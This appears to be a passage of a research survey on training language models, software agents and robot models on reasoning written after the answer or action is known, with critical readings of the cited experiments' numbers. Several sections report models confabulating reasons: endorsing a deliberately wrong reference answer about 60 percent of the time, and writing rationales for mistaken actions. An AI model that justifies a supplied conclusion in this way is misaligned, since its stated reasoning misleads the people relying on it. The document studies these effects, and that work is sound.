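The programming experiment comes somewhat closer to recorded actions. The narrator saw a working program and wrote the reasoning behind it. Lee and colleagues kept only cases where the final code passed its tests. On MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python problems, the student solved 58.8 percent, compared with 68.3 percent for a student whose narrator had not seen the program. The gap ranged from 5 to 12 percentage points across three runs.

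They also tested STaR's recipe, in which the narrator sees the answer only for problems it failed. Adding these rescued problems lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 95.2 to 91.2. The same step had helped GPT-J in 2022, because GPT-J started with very low scores and could learn a lot from new problems. Qwen3-8B could already solve nearly everything in the test, so its score was more likely to fall than rise. STaR's clearest gain on language tasks was also on multiple-choice questions, which need little derivation.

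Lee and colleagues found no harm on multiple-choice tests. Their two students scored 54.8 and 54.0 percent on MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the student trained on answer-conditioned reasoning scored slightly higher, at 40.2 percent to the other's 37.6. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is limited to tasks in which a model must derive its answer.

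That conclusion is broader than the test supports. Both students had trained on mathematics, so the result shows only that the damage did not spread to multiple-choice questions. The experiment did not examine whether rationales written *for* multiple-choice questions with the answer in view are harmless.

### Measuring dependence on the answer

Looking for an answer that appears early in the reasoning works when the answer is a number, but a long chat reply has no single line to look for. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures that also work for such replies.

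Suppose a user asks "What should I cook on a cold evening?" and the reply is "Lentil soup with cumin." The narrator, who has seen the reply, writes this rationale: "The user wants something warming. A lentil soup would be filling and easy."

*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the reply's distinctive words that also appear in the rationale, excluding words already in the question. For example, if the distinctive words are "lentil", "soup" and "cumin", and the rationale contains only the first two, the score is 2/3 with equal weighting. The actual formula gives rarer words more weight.

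*Trajectory anchoring* measures how much the reply helps a model predict the rationale as it unfolds:

A_traj = average of [ H(next token | *Q*, *R* so far) − H(next token | *Q*, *A*, *R* so far) ]

*Q* is the question, *A* the reply and *R* the rationale. H is entropy, the model's uncertainty about what comes next. After the words "warming. A" in a rationale, a model given only the question might assign equal probability to four foods, an entropy of 2 bits. A model also given the reply might assign equal probability to only two, an entropy of 1 bit. The difference at that point is 1 bit, and Peng and colleagues average this difference over five points in each rationale.

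*Probabilistic anchoring* works in the other direction and measures how much the rationale helps a model predict the reply:

A_prob = [ ℓ(*A* | *Q*, *R*) − ℓ(*A* | *Q*) ] / ( −ℓ(*A* | *Q*) )

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the reply's tokens, and the researchers limit the score to between 0 and 1. If each token of the reply has a surprisal of 5 bits given the question alone and 4 bits given both the question and the rationale, the score is (−4 + 5) / 5 = 0.2.

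A high probabilistic score is hard to interpret, because good reasoning should make its conclusion easier to predict. Yang and colleagues rewarded their *StarCraft* narrator for a very similar quantity, although the narrator had not seen the action. Trajectory anchoring seems more useful here, since it directly compares reasoning written with the answer to reasoning written without it.

### Telling the narrator to hide the answer

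An obvious remedy is to tell the narrator not to give the answer away. Peng and colleagues tried one prompt that forbade any hint of the solution, and a stricter one that threatened punishment by "the Almighty Ruler" for any leak. They compared both with a plain request to explain the reply, and with a method of their own that has the narrator write an outline first. Qwen3-4B wrote the rationales. The scores below are rescaled so that the middle of the four methods is about 50 on the last two measures, and reasoning written without the answer is 0:

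| Narrator's instructions | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain the reply | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Explain it without revealing it | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the reply removed a few of the reply's words from the rationale, but it made the writing process depend more on the reply. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people who try not to think of a white bear have to keep checking whether they are thinking of one. Likewise, a model may have to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it.

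This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. It predicts, for example, that the model should attend more to the answer while it writes, which they leave for later work. The effect was much weaker when they repeated the analysis with Qwen3-8B, where the trajectory score rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, or to 50.4 with threats. An earlier measure had seemed to show the same increase, but most of it disappeared when they compared it with reasoning written without the answer, and they replaced the measure.

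The trajectory score could also rise for a simpler reason, without the model checking for anything. A rationale that avoids mentioning something is hard to predict for a reader who doesn't know what it is avoiding.

In the outline method, the narrator first lists the steps of the reasoning. Each step has one of eight labels, such as "plan", "infer", "branch" or "evaluate", and a short description of what to do. The description should leave out the result, so it might say "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The narrator then writes a full rationale from the list. For the soup, the outline might be to work out what suits a cold evening, compare several kinds of dish, and check how much effort each takes. The outline doesn't mention lentils, and the narrator can write the next sentence by following it instead of steering toward the reply.

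Each label is one of eight, so it can carry at most 3 bits about the answer, and the labels in a ten-step outline can carry at most 30. But the descriptions can leak more, and the narrator still has the answer while it writes the full rationale, so Peng and colleagues don't claim a mathematical guarantee. When they swapped the reply for a different one and had the narrator write again, the rationale changed almost as much with the outline as without it (0.80 against 0.81 on a measure of word overlap). The outline made the text less dependent on the answer, but the text still depended on it heavily.

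### Effects on Peng and colleagues' students

The team had a much larger Qwen model write rationales for 100,000 chat questions under each set of instructions, and trained several students on them. For one version, they first trained the narrator to write good outlines. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training text | Arena-Hard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
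| No training | not reported | not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Explain the reply | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Explain without revealing, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Outline first, trained narrator | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Hiding the reply helped slightly on Arena-Hard, which uses single requests, but hurt on MultiChallenge, which uses longer conversations. The outline helped on all four tests, but the best student still scored far below the untrained model on AIME.

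That whole drop may not be due to the narrator having seen the answers. The chat questions contained little mathematics of this kind, and the AIME comparison includes no student trained on reasoning written without the replies. The gain from the trained narrator may also have another source. Its training examples came from reasoning by Qwen3-Max, a stronger model, so it may simply have learned to write better rationales.

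A smaller experiment with 16,000 questions includes the missing comparison, but only on Arena-Hard. Training on Qwen3-Max-Preview's ordinary reasoning gave a score of 45.2. Explaining a finished reply gave 44.0, outlining first gave 48.2, and the trained narrator gave 55.1. For open-ended chat, seeing the answer lowered the score only slightly, and with an outline it seems to have raised it. This is quite different from mathematics. Many replies to a chat message are acceptable, so a student that can't reproduce the narrator's reasoning may still write a good one.

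The GPQA-Diamond scores are also a reason to be less confident in Lee and colleagues' multiple-choice result. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 58.1 in Peng and colleagues' test but only 41.9 in Lee and colleagues'. If Lee and colleagues' setup gave the model less chance to reason, damage to its reasoning would have been harder to detect.

### Explaining the wrong answer

A narrator that works backward from the answer it is given can be expected to justify a wrong answer too. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, tested this by replacing the correct answer in the model's prompt with a randomly chosen wrong one. Wang recommends the same test for narrators of human decisions.

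The model endorsed the wrong answer on 59.1 percent of 44 science questions and 62.5 percent of 40 biology questions. Ordinary mistakes would have led it to that particular answer about 13 or 14 percent of the time. In one kind of case, the correct option was C, the prompt gave A as the answer, and the model explained why A was right and why this ruled out B, C and D.

The samples are small and include no mathematics. The model also had good reason to accept a reference answer over its own judgment, because it got only 29.3 percent of the four-option science questions right unaided.

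Ma and colleagues also put the correct answer in a teacher model's prompt and had the teacher score the student's own attempts, token by token. This raised a small Qwen model's average over four tasks only slightly, from 21.2 to 22.6 percent. It raised the mathematics score of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini from 55.2 to 62.0 percent, which tied for the best result of any method they tried. The method may have done no harm here because the student wrote its attempts without the answer, so it never had to copy a solution that begins with the conclusion.

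Even Ma and colleagues used answer-conditioned rationales, because two of their datasets had no usable reasoning. They gave a large Qwen model the questions with the verified answers and asked it to write the reasoning.

A correct answer doesn't ensure correct reasoning either. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines questions that require several facts in sequence. To say where the director of a film was born, for instance, a model has to identify the director and then the birthplace. The researchers gave models the correct answers, had them write rationales, and compared these step by step with reference reasoning. Even for questions that the model could answer unaided, the rationales often left out key facts, followed a faulty path or added irrelevant steps. Giving the model the supporting evidence helped a lot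 on the HotpotQA dataset, but it helped less, and less consistently, on MuSiQue.

A rationale could differ from the reference and still be valid, but one that omits a key fact is poor training data. A later section covers what students learn from faulty reasoning.

### From answers to actions

Apart from the deliberate swaps, the narrators in these experiments explained answers that were correct or at least carefully prepared, and in Lee and colleagues' main experiment the narrator and the student were copies of the same model. The results apply to recorded actions only by analogy, because a recorded action may be a mistake or one of several equally good moves, and the actor may work quite differently from both the narrator and the student.

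The analogy is probably strongest when the actor had to search. Suppose a programmer spends an hour looking for a bug and then changes line 40. A narrator that sees the change can write "the problem must be in line 40", much like "Try 12" in the puzzle. The student learns to name a line without learning how to find it. The analogy is weaker for a click on "Next" at the bottom of a finished form, because the student can see the reason for the click on the page.

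How much of the record the narrator sees also matters. Each action reveals only one step, and a student at work gets new information after every command that can correct a bad guess, which a mathematics problem doesn't provide. The narrator in *CoT-Factory* never sees past the current action, but one with hindsight, like the narrator in *EvoCUA*, could mention line 40 in the rationale for the programmer's first command.

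## Do reconstructed reasons help train software and computer-use agents?

*ReAct Meets ActRe* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to train an agent on reasons written after the actions were chosen. A ReAct agent writes a thought and then acts. In ActRe, a language model is given the history and an already chosen action, and it writes a reason for that action. The developer then puts the reason before the action in the training data, so the data look as if the agent had thought first.

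Yang and colleagues used reconstructed reasons to help their agent explore. When the agent failed a training task, they ran it on the same task many more times, with a 50 percent chance at each step that a randomly drawn action would replace the agent's own choice. The random actions came without reasons, so GPT-3.5 wrote them. Runs that completed the task were added to the training data, including the reasons GPT-3.5 had made up.

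These reasons can't reflect why the actor chose those actions, because they were picked at random, but they can still be sensible. On one task in WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent acting alone bought the first product it opened, which only partly matched the request. With random actions mixed in, it opened that product, went back, tried another, returned to the first, and then found a perfect match on the next page. The second run counts as a success, so the student trains on its detours too.

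The students were based on the small model Mistral-7B. On AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, their success on unseen tasks rose from 86 to 96 percent after two rounds of exploration and training. On WebShop, their success rose from 45.4 to 49.0 percent after one round and then stopped rising, just below the human average of 50 percent.

How much of the gain came from the reasons is unknown, because Yang and colleagues didn't train a student on the same runs without them. One of their comparisons suggests the reasons contributed little on WebShop. When they fine-tuned on the enlarged set of successful runs, the score was 45.6 percent, one more task out of 500 than before exploration. The score reached 49.0 percent only when they also trained the student away from its own failed runs.

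### What later narrators see

Later systems mostly explain actions that a person or a capable model chose. They differ in what the narrator sees and in what happens to bad steps:

| System | Actor | Narrator | Does later information reach the narrator? | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ActRe | Random draw | GPT-3.5 | No | The run must complete the task |
| PC Agent-E | People on Windows | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | People discard bad recordings |
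| OpenCUA | People on three operating systems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Through a second prompt that compares screens | The second prompt rejects bad steps |
| WebSTAR | OpenAI's computer-use model | o4-mini | No | A grader scores each action |
| VideoAgentTrek | People in YouTube tutorials | GPT-5 | Yes, the next screen and later speech | None for the thoughts |
| CoT-Factory | A language model | A trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model | No | A model checks claims against the history |

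*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) introduces PC Agent-E. Two people recorded 312 tasks in a day, and Claude then wrote a thought for each step in order, using the task, the screenshot, the action, and its thoughts from earlier steps. This makes the thoughts read as one continuous plan, but a wrong guess about the person's plan at the second step can carry over to the tenth. The narrator in *CoT-Factory* uses only recorded information at each step, not its own earlier thoughts, so it can also process all the steps in parallel.

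Claude saw screenshots with red marks where the person had clicked, and He and colleagues told it never to mention the marks and to write without hindsight. In *WebSTAR*, He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) gave o4-mini similar instructions. Neither project measured how much the action shaped the thought. The instructions may not be enough, because Peng and colleagues found that telling a narrator to hide an answer hardly reduced the text's dependence on the answer.

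For WebSTAR, He and colleagues also warned o4-mini that the action might be wrong, but told it to "focus on finding rationale and reasoning for the given action". They were therefore asking for a confabulation whenever the action was a mistake. To remove such steps, they had a separate grader score each action from 0 to 10, and trained the student only on steps that scored above 5. Even in successful runs, fewer than half of the steps passed. In a check of 100 steps, a person rejected 11 of the 47 that the grader had accepted. If that is typical, roughly a quarter of the thoughts in the training data are rationales for actions that a person would consider wrong.

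### How later events leak into a reason

Suppose someone looking for the proxy settings opens a menu called "Advanced" and finds them there. A narrator that has seen the next screen can write "The proxy settings are under Advanced, so I'll open it." But the person may only have been guessing, and the student won't see the next screen before it has to act. A narrator that hasn't seen the next screen would be more likely to write "The settings are probably under Advanced", which the student can also work out.

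*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds this leak into its method. The team's software infers clicks and typing from 39,000 YouTube tutorials, which yields 1.52 million steps. For each step, GPT-5 receives the screens before and after the action and a transcript of the speech within a minute of the action. The team asks GPT-5 for a first-person thought that includes a brief summary of what changes between the two screens, then places that thought before the action.

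The speech could be an advantage, though. Someone who says "I'm hiding this column because nobody needs the totals" gives a reason that a click log doesn't contain, and an actor's own words help people guess the actor's thoughts accurately. But Lu and colleagues told GPT-5 to treat speech as a weak hint and to prefer the screen when the two conflict. That instruction makes more sense for working out what someone clicked than for working out why they clicked it.

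A more basic problem is that the actions being explained can be wrong. In a manual check of 500 inferred actions from unseen tutorials, only 65.8 percent would plausibly have produced the change on the screen. In many of the other cases, GPT-5 would be explaining an action that the person in the tutorial did not take.

In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use later information more carefully. They collected 22,625 recorded tasks and gave Claude several roles. As the *reflector*, Claude compares the screens before and after an action. If the step was wrong or redundant, it explains why, and the student doesn't train on that step. If the step was right, it describes what changed. As the *generator*, Claude writes the thought for each step with the reflections on earlier steps in view. At step six, the student can also see what its action at step five did, so the thought for step six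 can point out and correct a mistake without using information from later steps.

Using later screens to choose which steps to keep might still make the student slightly too confident. If a person guesses among three menus, the guess stays in the training data only if it was right, so the student sees mostly guesses that worked.

Wang and colleagues also found that the pictures can reveal where to click. When someone clicks a button, the mouse pointer is already on it, so a student could learn to click wherever the pointer is. To prevent this, they show the student the last distinct frame before the mouse started moving.

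### Training with and without the thoughts

WebSTAR has the cleanest comparison among the systems that work from screenshots. He and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on the same filtered steps, with and without the thoughts. They report how often a single run succeeds, and how often at least one of four runs does. All figures are percentages:

| Student and test | One run, without thoughts | One run, with thoughts | Four runs, without thoughts | Four runs, with thoughts |
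| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, WebVoyager | 44.8 | 43.3 | 57.2 | 64.2 |
| 7B, Mind2Web-Live | 23.0 | 17.0 | 28.4 | 38.6 |
| 7B, Online-Mind2Web | 22.8 | 17.0 | 27.7 | 29.4 |
| 32B, WebVoyager | 48.6 | 45.7 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| 32B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.8 | 20.4 | 37.5 | 39.7 |
| 32B, Online-Mind2Web | 23.2 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 38.1 |

The thoughts lowered single-run success in five of six comparisons but raised the four-run score in all six. The margins of error on the Mind2Web tests are about 5 points for the smaller student, so the individual differences are uncertain, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

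Thoughts appear to make the agent's results less consistent, although He and colleagues conclude that they make it more reliable and help "reduce variance in decision-making". A student that solved the same tasks every time would score the same in four runs as in one. For the 7B student on Mind2Web-Live, the gap between the two scores grew from 5.4 points to 21.6 with thoughts, so its results varied more from run to run. This variation is useful to a developer who can run an agent four times and recognize the successful attempt, but someone who runs it once would probably be better off without the thoughts.

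For OpenCUA, Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of model-written reasoning. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, a student scored 11.5 percent with short thoughts in the style of an earlier system and 15.3 percent with longer, reflective ones. They attribute the gain to better error correction, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately. A student trained on screens and actions alone scored 4.4 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for the full method. The full method also changed other things, including the mix of training data, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the reasoning.

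Another of their results suggests that some of the benefit of the thoughts comes from training on them. The best student had trained on a mixture of examples, some with thoughts and some with only a short description of the action. It scored 18.5 percent when it wrote a thought before acting and 16.9 percent when it didn't. A student trained only on examples with thoughts scored 13.1 percent, even though it wrote thoughts in the test. Writing a thought at each step therefore made less difference than the mixture of training formats.

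The other two projects didn't test the thoughts separately. For PC Agent-E, training on the human recordings with rebuilt thoughts raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 14.9 to 17.2 percent on a benchmark of 141 Windows tasks, a gain of about three tasks. The score reached 36.0 percent when He and colleagues added training examples in which Claude chose nine actions of its own for each recorded screen. Claude reasoned before it acted in those examples, so the larger gain isn't evidence that reconstructed reasons help. It also doesn't show that they are worse than reasoning done before acting, because the added examples made the dataset ten times as large. For VideoAgentTrek, adding the tutorials raised success on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, from 9.3 to 14.1 percent, but that comparison measures the combined effect of the screens, actions and thoughts.

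### Hiding real reasoning and rebuilding it

Unlike these projects, *CoT-Factory* could compare rebuilt reasons with the actor's own written reasoning, because its recordings of command-line work included the reasoning of the model that did the work. Zhu and colleagues hid this reasoning from the narrator, had the narrator write a replacement, and trained one student on the replacement and another on the original.

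These are the results for a student based on Qwen3.5-4B, in percent. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and its scores are averages over three runs. The other columns are tests for more general agents:

| Training | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 1.0 | GAIA | VITA-Cross | AutomationBench | DeepPlanning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.35 | 28.75 | 44.85 | 10.00 | 19.71 | 21.25 |
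| Actions only | 3.33 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Original reasoning in view, but training only on actions | 19.48 | 10.00 | 43.64 | 10.25 | 21.15 | 24.59 |
| Original reasoning | 28.46 | 36.67 | 47.88 | 18.50 | 27.61 | 28.96 |
| CoT-Factory | 26.96 | 34.58 | 43.03 | 19.00 | 27.23 | 23.96 |
| Trace Inversion | 13.48 | 27.08 | 35.15 | 8.75 | 17.10 | 5.41 |
| RLT | 10.48 | 22.92 | 30.30 | 4.50 | 8.61 | 13.33 |
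| VR | 13.10 | 25.83 | 33.93 | 9.50 | 18.86 | 5.83 |

The untrained model scored 18.35 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Training on actions alone lowered its score to 3.33 percent, probably because the student learned to issue commands without thinking first. Training that included the rebuilt reasons raised the score to 26.96 percent. Much of the difference between the two trained models therefore comes from preventing the damage done by training on actions alone, and the gain of 8.61 points over the untrained model is a fairer measure of the reasons' benefit. Removing the thoughts may have done so little harm in WebSTAR because its students started from models that were less used to reasoning at length.

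Original reasoning gained 10.11 points on the same test. Zhu and colleagues define *gain recovery* as

(*s* − *s*_base) / (*s*_real − *s*_base)

where *s* is the score of the student with rebuilt reasoning, *s*_base is the score without training and *s*_real is the score with the original reasoning. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 this is 8.61 / 10.11, or 85 percent. The average is 68 percent for this student and 64 percent for a larger one with 9 billion parameters.

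These averages are somewhat high. They cover eight measures, four of them from Terminal-Bench, and count any loss as zero. Training on the reconstructed reasoning lowered both students' GAIA scores, by 1.82 and 3.88 points, and counting those losses in full would lower the averages to about 61 and 52 percent. Zhu and colleagues found that the students sometimes never submitted a final answer on GAIA, and they attribute this to a bias in the reconstructed data. Training on the original reasoning raised GAIA scores, so the reconstruction apparently lost something that helps an agent finish.

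Even so, writing reasons with the action in view did much less harm on Terminal-Bench than Lee and colleagues found in mathematics. One reason may be that the narrator learned from reasoning that DeepSeek had written before choosing its own actions, so it was imitating someone solving a problem rather than defending a solution.

That also makes it harder to say where the gain came from. DeepSeek is a much stronger model than the students, and they may have benefited from its habits of reasoning whether or not the text suited the recorded actions. Training a student on DeepSeek's own thoughts and actions would have tested this. It would also have been useful to train a student on reasoning that an open model wrote before arriving at the recorded action. Zhu and colleagues compare that approach with their own only on computing time and coverage. It took 1,243 GPU hours, while theirs took 623.

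### When a likely action hides a false reason

Students trained with the last three methods in the table scored below the untrained model on every test. Trace Inversion, which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) introduced in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trains a narrator to write reasoning for a known output. RLT also rewards the narrator when its text makes the recorded action more likely. VR generates several candidate texts and keeps the one that makes the action most likely. Zhu and colleagues ran all three methods themselves on long agent records, so the scores may not reflect how well the methods work on the tasks their inventors intended.

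RLT and VR both depend on the probability of the action. The usual score for an action *a* of *m* tokens, given the history *h* and a rationale *r*, is

ℓ(*a* | *h*, *r*) = −Σⱼ log *p*(*a*ⱼ | *h*, *r*, earlier tokens of *a*)

and a lower score means a more likely action. Here is a made-up case. An agent has run twelve tests, nine passed, and its next command opens the file parser.py. One rationale reads "Three tests fail with syntax errors, so something is wrong with how the input is read." Another reads "Four tests fail, so I'll open parser.py." Suppose the command has probability 0.5 after the first and 0.9 after the second. The scores are then 0.69 and 0.11, and the filter prefers the second, which contains a subtraction error. It wins because it names the file.

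Wording alone can also change the ranking. If a harmless rephrasing shifts the log-probability of each token by at most ε, it can shift the total for a command of *m* tokens by as much as *m*ε, which can be large for long commands. Dividing by length doesn't help, because every candidate explains the same action and so every total is divided by the same *m*.

Using this score as a training reward did more damage than using it as a filter. As RLT's narrator trained, its rewards rose, but its text became less varied and it followed instructions less well. Its first attempts passed the quality check 36 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Trace Inversion and 89 percent for *CoT-Factory*.

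The check that Zhu and colleagues use would catch the false subtraction. The rationale would pass the first judgment, because it could reasonably lead to the command. But a model also compares each problem and plan with the recorded history, and this comparison would expose the error, since twelve minus nine is three. One false item is enough to reject the whole text. The model's input for this comparison includes nothing that happened after the command.

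Splitting the text matters. When Zhu and colleagues asked a model to judge a whole rationale at once, it would accept a text on one attempt and flag a hallucination in the same text on another. They compared the steps of their method on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three runs each:

| Narrator and check | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Trained on 10,000 steps, no factual check | 23.3% |
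| Trained on 70,000 steps, no factual check | 31.3% |
| The same, judging each rationale as a whole | 30.6% |
| The same, judging each problem and plan | 37.3% |
| The same, with extra weight on the action | 38.0% |

The item-by-item check added nine successes in 150 runs, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Putting extra weight on the action added one success. It helped mainly with long histories, raising first-attempt acceptance by 24 points for those between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Without the extra weight, acceptance was 63 percent for those histories and 85 percent for histories under 16,000 tokens.

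The size of the narrator's training set made at least as much difference as the check, and Zhu and colleagues could use a larger set because they reduced the computation that training needs. Normally, each training example repeats the whole history up to its step. Three steps with histories of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens and rationales of 1,000 tokens each would then take 63,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues process the longest history once and attach each rationale at the right point, which takes 33,000 tokens. On their real data, this cut training from 471 to 86 GPU hours.

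However, a rationale that passes the check isn't necessarily useful. In Trace Inversion, student models trained on rationales that had passed did worse than the untrained model, although nearly a fifth of the steps had no accepted rationale.

Variety in the rationales seems to matter too. Zhu and colleagues changed the narrator's *temperature*, which controls how often it departs from its most probable wording. Students averaged 31.3 percent on the 50 tasks at a temperature of 0.3 and 38.0 percent at 1.0. At both temperatures, the narrator found an acceptable rationale for over 99 percent of steps, so the pass rate did not show which training set was better.

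### Does recovering the gain mean recovering the reasons?

A high gain recovery is evidence that, on some tests, students trained on the rebuilt text do nearly as well as students trained on the original, but it is weak evidence that the two texts give the same reasons. Students score well if they learn to choose good commands, and several lines of thought can lead to the same good command. On VITA-Cross, the rebuilt reasoning recovered 106 percent of the gain, a figure that could not exceed 100 percent if it measured the share of the actor's reasons recovered.

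The effect of temperature also suggests that students don't need a close match to the actor's own reasons. At a low temperature, the narrator mostly generates the reasons to which it assigns the highest probability. If students benefited from getting the actor's own reason at each step, and the narrator's guesses were reasonably good, these texts should have worked best, but they worked worst. Students may instead need reasoning that is accurate about the task and as varied as real reasoning, regardless of whose reasons they are.

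Zhu and colleagues had both the original and the rebuilt rationale for each step but did not report how closely they agree. As with the *OPeRA* shoppers, judges could check whether a rebuilt rationale matches the original from its own step more closely than it matches the original from another step where the agent ran a similar command.

Even a reconstruction that perfectly matched the original text would recover only what the actor wrote. Zhu and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it computes its answer, so the original text could also misrepresent how the actor chose its commands.

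## Do reconstructed reasons help robots and self-driving cars?

Most robot recordings come from people who steer an arm by remote control and write nothing down, so, unlike with *CoT-Factory*, there is no original reasoning to compare a reconstruction with. Researchers can still measure whether training on reconstructed reasoning makes a robot better at its tasks. They usually test this with a *vision-language-action model*, which first learns from images and text and then learns to output motor commands.

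### Embodied chain of thought

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, added text to about 60,000 demonstrations from Bridge V2, a dataset recorded on a small robot arm. Their software labeled each moment of a recording in several steps:

1. One model describes the scene, and an object detector draws a box around each object it finds.
2. A program reads the arm's recorded positions over the next four time steps and turns the motion into one of 729 stock phrases, such as "move left".
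3. Other vision models locate the gripper in the image.
4. Gemini 1.0, a language model from Google, receives the instruction, the scene description and the movement phrases. It writes a plan for the task, names the subtask at each moment, and briefly explains the subtask and the movement.

The student learns to write all of this before each action. That takes about 350 tokens per step, while the action itself takes seven.

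Only Gemini's explanations are reasons in the usual sense. For example, "The bowl is on the left, so the robot needs to move left" is a guess about why a person moved the arm. "Move left" is a measured fact about the recording, although the program measures it from motion that happens after the student has to write the phrase.

Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 trials per model on a real arm, with objects and instructions that were often new to it. These are the success rates, in percent, with standard errors of about 4 points:

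| Model | Familiar camera view | Unfamiliar camera view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, trained on the same recordings without added text | 44 | 30 |
| RT-2-X, about eight times larger and trained on more robot data | 47 | 48 |
| Added text about subtasks only | 48 | 48 |
| All of the added text | 66 | 64 |

OpenVLA and the model with all of the text started from the same base model and were trained on the same demonstrations, so the text accounts for the difference. Text about subtasks provided only 4 of the 22 points gained in the familiar view, but 18 of the 34 gained in the unfamiliar one.

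Results varied a lot by task. In the familiar view, the success rate for putting "the edible object" in a bowl rose from 25 to 88 percent, while the rate for putting a mushroom in a tall cup fell from 80 to 30 percent. Each figure comes from about ten trials or fewer.

People could also correct the robot through its written reasoning. On three of the hardest tasks, the robot succeeded 32 percent of the time. Its success rate rose by 48 percentage points when a person could interrupt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall" and ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to match. Some of that gain comes from the person's knowledge, but OpenVLA gained less when it received the same kind of help through a changed instruction.

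### Does the robot have to write the text?

The added text could help because the robot reads its own reasoning before it moves, or because learning to write the text teaches it to notice useful things. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, built versions of the method that separate these possibilities. They tested them on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, against a standard model trained without the text:

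| What the model does with the text | Does it write text in use? | Change in success, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learns to write it first, then trains on actions alone | No | +5.4 |
| Learns text and actions at the same time, from separate examples | No | +1.9 |
| Has it in view while learning actions, but never learns to write it | No | +2.9 |
| Receives meaningless filler tokens instead | No, only filler | −3.8 |

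The filler tokens gave the model more computation but no added information. They made the model worse, so extra computation is probably not the explanation, at least for this small model of about a billion parameters.

The most successful of the methods that use less computation was *reasoning dropout*. Only some training examples include the reasoning text, so the model learns to act with or without it. With the text switched off, the model succeeded 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 90.8 percent for a model that always wrote its reasoning. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from training on the text.

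Learning to write the text seems to matter more than having it in context. The same was true of Zhu and colleagues' command-line agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

The simulated result did not fully carry over to the real arm, where the dropout student did better with its reasoning switched on. With the reasoning off, the arm more often picked up the wrong object or bumped into things. Chen and colleagues suspect that the text for any one LIBERO task varies so little that a model can memorize it, whereas Bridge has thousands of tasks. Writing the full text gave the best results on the real arm but limited the robot to about one decision per second, compared with at least 3.5 without it.

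If much of the benefit comes from training, it matters less whether the text matches what the person steering the robot arm was thinking. A box around the carrot is correct or incorrect regardless of that person's thoughts, and a model that learns to draw the box learns to locate carrots.

### Movements help more than reasons

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), from Xiaomi Robotics and several universities, tests each kind of label separately. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on VLABench, a simulated benchmark that requires common sense and an understanding of indirect instructions. In some runs the model first trained on labeled Bridge recordings. The table gives the average success rate without any added text, then the change in points that each kind of label produced:

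| Text in the training data | No Bridge training | Bridge training | Bridge training with reasoning dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (success rate) | 19.0 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Reasoning | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement, in words | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Movement and reasoning | +5.2 | +3.0 | +3.2 |
| Path of the gripper, as points in the image | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
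| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Everything | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Reasoning alone did not help. Combining it with a description of the movement added about one point over the description alone. A difference this small may be due to chance, but it appears in all three columns. Most of the improvement came from the descriptions of where the gripper should go next, which state the action in advance without giving a reason for it.

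The large losses from gripper positions and object boxes have a different cause. The team got nearly exact labels for the benchmark's own data by replaying the simulator, but relied on detectors for Bridge. Detectors may place the same cup in slightly different positions in two almost identical frames, so the student has to learn different answers for the same view. The Xiaomi team call this "CoT contamination". Reasoning dropout removed most of the harm, probably because the student could still learn to act from examples without the faulty text.

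More labeled data did not help when the model had to write its text and then its action as one sequence. After training on four robot datasets beforehand, it scored 2.2 to 3.6 points lower on every part of VLABench than a model without that extra training. The team attributes this to errors in the text, which carry over into the action that follows.

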